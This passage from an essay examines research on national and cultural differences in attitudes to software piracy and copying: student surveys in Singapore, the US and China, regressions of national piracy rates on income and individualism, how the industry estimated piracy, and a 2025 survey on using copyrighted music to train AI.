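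Swinyard and colleagues concluded that Americans decide by rules and Asians by consequences. Part of their evidence is a score for how much the copying decision mattered to students, which was 1.15 for the Americans and 0.83 for the Singaporeans. The score is the distance between a group's favourite and least favourite choices, but the researchers treat it as the weight students put on legality. The Singaporeans' favourite choice was keeping a copy, and their least favourite was selling copies. Both were illegal, so the score cannot measure the Singaporeans' respect for the law.

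The cultural explanation also has less support than the survey results. Swinyard and colleagues trace Singaporean attitudes to Chinese calligraphy, movable type and a proverb about sharing, but they did not ask about any of these in their questionnaire. They also mention that shops in Singapore sold pirated programs for little more than the price of a blank disk. A student who could buy a program at that price might well think $800 unreasonable, whatever her cultural background.

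The American students may not have been typical either. The study describes their university only as "a major western U.S. university". Two of the researchers taught at Brigham Young University, a Mormon institution in Utah with a strict honour code. If the students came from there, they were probably more attached to rules than most young Americans. Swinyard and colleagues accept that their samples represent business students at two universities, not two nations, but they draw conclusions about "Asians" in general.

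*Cross-national Differences in Computer-Use Ethics* (1999) also reported statistically significant differences in attitudes to breaking software licences among nationalities that included Singaporeans, Americans, Swedes and the Dutch. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may still be small.

Questionnaires do not always work equally well in different countries. *An Exploratory Examination of Antecedents to Software Piracy*, by Setterstrom, Pearson and Aleassa, used a standard psychological theory in which people's intentions depend on their own attitudes and on what they think others expect. The theory predicted intentions to pirate software well among Americans but not among Jordanians.

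### American and Chinese students

In *Debunking Intellectual Property Myths*, Mandel, Olson and Fast (2020) also compared copying with taking physical things. They wrote twelve short stories in which someone used another person's patented vaccine, copyrighted textbook, physical books or land without permission. In one, a person scanned a textbook and sold access to 50 classmates. In another, a person took 50 printed textbooks and sold them to classmates. The owner lost the same amount in both. Other stories involved a benefit to the public. Participants rated whether the law should allow each act, from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely).

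The main study compared 101 white American students in the Pacific Northwest with 102 Chinese students in Yunnan, a southern province much poorer than Beijing or Shanghai. The table shows their average ratings across all four kinds of property.

| Who took the property, and why | American students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| A private person, for private gain | 11.2 | 32.4 |
| A private person, for public benefit | 35.5 | 43.3 |
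| A public body, for public benefit | 38.5 | 45.3 |

The Chinese students were much more lenient about private gain. The gap was smaller when the public benefited, and for a public body it was small enough to be due to chance. In the vaccine and textbook-copying stories, the two groups did not differ significantly when the purpose was public. They also gave similar answers when asked how important it was in general to comply with property rights, including intellectual property.

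The Chinese students were about as lenient about copyright as about physical books and land. A Confucian belief that culture belongs to everyone does not easily explain this, because it should make people more relaxed about copying a textbook than about taking a printed one. The Americans distinguished more sharply between intellectual and physical property, and were more lenient about intellectual property. Campaigners who call copying theft are therefore asking many Americans to equate copying with taking physical property, though they normally judge the two differently.

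However, this distinction depended on the purpose. In a pilot study, white American students firmly rejected both sellers, giving an average of 10 out of 100 to the person who sold scans and 7 to the one who sold stolen books. When a private person acted for the public's benefit, the averages were 41 for copying and 25 for taking physical books.

A public benefit raised the American ratings by 24 to 27 points and the Chinese ratings by only 11 to 13. This is almost the reverse of what Swinyard and colleagues would have predicted, since the benefit should have influenced the Chinese students more if Americans decide by rules and Asians by consequences. Singapore in 1990 was very different from Yunnan three decades later, but that is another reason not to treat "Asian" attitudes as a single thing.

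The study also measured how strongly students saw themselves as independent individuals and as members of a group. The Americans scored higher on both, although psychologists usually expect Chinese people to score higher on group membership. A stronger sense of group membership therefore cannot explain the Chinese students' leniency.

Mandel and colleagues suggest instead that the Chinese answers were so consistent because emperors had owned all property for thousands of years, but they don't test this. Some students may simply have answered carelessly. The Chinese ratings averaged closer to the middle of the scale, where the slider started, but also varied more from student to student. Careless answers could produce that pattern, but so could real disagreement.

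The pilot study came closer to separating the effects of culture from those of surroundings. At one American university, it compared 60 white Americans, 77 Americans of East Asian descent and 61 students who had grown up in East Asia and moved to the United States at 16 or later. All three groups lived under the same law and faced similar prices. If inherited culture strongly affected attitudes to copying, the students from East Asia should still have been more lenient. Their ratings did not differ significantly overall from those of the other two groups, and they thought it more important to comply with property laws.

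But people who choose to study in America may already think more like Americans, and with about 60 students in each group the study could have missed a modest difference. The students from East Asia gave the person who sold textbook scans an average of 21, about twice the white American average. The pilot is weak evidence that people lose some of their home country's attitudes when they move abroad.

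### National piracy rates

Economists and business scholars have tried to measure culture's influence by comparing the share of software pirated in each country. Husted (2000), in *The Impact of National Culture on Software Piracy*, found that piracy rates were related to national income per head, income inequality and individualism. Marron and Steel (2000), in *Which Countries Protect Intellectual Property?*, found less piracy in countries that were rich, individualist or good at enforcing contracts and protecting property.

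Husted took his scores for individualism from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who based them mainly on surveys of IBM employees around 1970. A high score means that people see themselves mainly as individuals, and a low score means that they see themselves mainly as members of a group, which researchers call collectivism.

Such studies use regression, a method that finds the formula that best predicts one number from others. *Global Software Piracy Revisited* gives a clear example, based on 49 countries in 1999:

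Piracy rate (%) = 47.6 + 0.295 × collectivism − 0.00076 × income per head in dollars

The formula predicts that, at an income of $20,000 per head, 56 per cent of software is pirated in a country that scores 80 out of 100 for collectivism and 38 per cent in a country that scores 20.

Some real countries fit this pattern. Hong Kong and Singapore were richer than New Zealand but had piracy rates of 56 and 51 per cent, against 31 per cent in New Zealand. Income cannot explain that gap. A long-standing difference in legal tradition cannot explain it either, since all three had inherited British copyright law, although they may have enforced it differently. This comparison is probably the best argument in these studies that culture affects piracy.

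However, most rich countries in the sample were also individualist, and most poor ones collectivist. Income alone explained 63.7 per cent of the variation in piracy rates between countries, and adding collectivism raised this to 73.9 per cent. The share credited to each factor depends on which is counted first, so these figures don't show that income matters about six times as much as culture. The article's figures imply a correlation of about 0.75 between wealth and individualism, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also imply that collectivism alone would explain about 65 per cent of the variation, slightly more than income did.

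| Part of the variation in piracy rates | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Only income can explain it | 9 per cent |
| Only collectivism can explain it | 10 per cent |
| Either could explain it | 55 per cent |
| Neither explains it | 26 per cent |

More than half of the variation could therefore be due to income, culture or both, and a regression on these countries cannot show which. The article concludes from a standard check that the overlap between income and culture is not a problem. That check shows whether the regression can estimate the two effects with reasonable precision, but not whether either one is a cause. Wealth may itself make people more individualist by making them less dependent on relatives and neighbours.

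Other differences between countries make this harder still. Rich individualist countries also tended to have efficient courts and software companies that lobbied for protection. Marron and Steel included institutions in their analysis, but no study of a few dozen countries can allow for everything that might matter. Yang, Sonmez and colleagues (2009) again found income to be the strongest influence, explaining 59 to 74 per cent of the variation. Individualism added 4 to 10 percentage points.

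Income is also more strongly linked to piracy among poorer countries. *Global Software Piracy Revisited* found that an extra $1,000 of income per head went with a piracy rate about 3.2 points lower among countries with incomes below $6,000 per head, but only 0.8 points lower among richer ones. This would make sense if people in poor countries copy software because they cannot afford it, while people in rich countries have a wider range of reasons.

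The findings on inequality are less consistent. *Infringing Nations* (Kigerl, 2013) cites studies that found less software piracy in more unequal countries and one that found more music piracy there.

Husted thought that anti-piracy campaigns in collectivist countries should present copying as shameful for the family, school or firm, and put less emphasis on crime. That goes well beyond his evidence. Even if collectivist countries have more piracy, the collectivist people in them may not be the ones who copy. The correlation also does not show that shame would work better than, for example, a lower price.

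### How the industry counted pirated software

The piracy rates came from software industry groups with an interest in the result. Husted used figures from the Business Software Alliance, which campaigns against piracy. Kigerl explains that the Alliance's consultants estimated how many programs businesses had installed on their computers, subtracted the number sold legally, and counted the rest as pirated.

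The estimated piracy rate depends heavily on how many programs the consultants assume each computer has. Suppose companies in a country bought 100,000 computers and 300,000 legal programs. The piracy rate is 40 per cent if the consultants assume five programs on each computer, but 25 per cent if they assume four. The early assumptions came from research in the United States, and it is unclear how the consultants adjusted them for other countries.

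From 2003, a new consultancy surveyed users in 15 countries and estimated the piracy figures for the rest. It did not disclose its method, but Kigerl cites a suggestion that it used national wealth. If so, the link that later studies found between income and piracy may partly result from how the figures were estimated. This problem would not affect the studies from 2000, which used older figures.

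Kigerl tried other measures of piracy for 107 countries, including the number of BitTorrent trackers in each, which are servers that help file sharers find one another. Poorer and less technologically developed countries had higher piracy rates but less piracy in total. Kigerl concluded that policy should concentrate on rich countries, where piracy probably costs copyright owners more.

That advice may suit a record company, but total piracy is no better as a measure of attitudes. A country with few computers will have little file sharing even if everyone approves of it, and a tracker in Sweden can serve people anywhere. The industry's rates have a similar limitation, because they cover software in businesses and would have missed music copied to MiniDisc.

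### AI training in eight countries

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan about AI and music. The French streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned the survey and published the results. Sixty-five per cent said "it shouldn't be allowed to use copyrighted material to train AI-models" that create music, and 73 per cent said it was unethical for AI companies to use such material to generate new music without clear approval from the original artist.

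These figures suggest that opposition to unlicensed training extends beyond professional artists. But Deezer's announcement combines the results from the eight countries, so it cannot show whether Japanese and American people disagree. If each country had the same number of respondents, the total of 65 per cent could result from 65 per cent in every country, or from 70 per cent in seven countries and 30 per cent in Japan.

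The survey may also have encouraged critical answers. It began by playing three songs and asking which were made by AI. Ninety-seven per cent of people failed, and 52 per cent felt uncomfortable that they could not tell the difference. Failing the test may have made people less generous to AI companies than usual. Deezer is also not neutral, since it had signed a global statement on AI training and promotes its own tool for detecting AI music.

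The question about training did not mention payment or an opt-out, so a person who wanted musicians to receive a fee might have given the same answer as one who wanted a complete ban. The survey therefore cannot show whether people in these countries would prefer a compulsory licence like the one proposed in India or an exclusive right like the one American campaigners want.

### Differences within countries

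People from the same country often differ more from each other than national averages do. In the comparison of American and Chinese students, nationality accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in students' average ratings, and the rest was between students of the same nationality. The gap between the two nationalities was wider for private gain alone. Even there, a randomly chosen Chinese student would be more lenient than a randomly chosen American student only about seven times in ten, assuming the ratings were normally distributed.

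Attitudes also vary within countries. Mandel's *The Public Psychology of Intellectual Property* surveyed more than 1,700 American adults and found that their views on what the law should be varied with age and income. Among the children who watched the puppets, a year or two of age mattered more than nationality, because by five or six, children in all three countries disliked the copycat.

Knowing the law seems to matter less. Mandel, Fast and Olson found in *Intellectual Property Law's Plagiarism Fallacy* (2015) that knowing the law did not affect Americans' opinions about what it should be. That fits the results for the Singaporean students, who knew more about software copyright than the Americans they were compared with but supported it less.

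Some evidence on income does not depend on comparing national cultures. Kigerl cites a study by Bezmen and colleagues that found higher estimated rates of software piracy in poorer American states. Those estimates may have the same faults as the national ones, and the states differ in more than income, but it is hard to attribute the pattern to Confucianism or to the age of American copyright law.

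Comparisons of students cannot show how much occupation affects attitudes, because business students in Singapore and America have not yet spent a career earning royalties or paying for software. Mandel and colleagues add that students in different countries may resemble each other more than the general populations of those countries do, because they are similar in age and share parts of a global culture. In the British consultation on AI, respondents did have careers to protect, and those in the creative industries mostly wanted the opposite rules from those in the technology sector.
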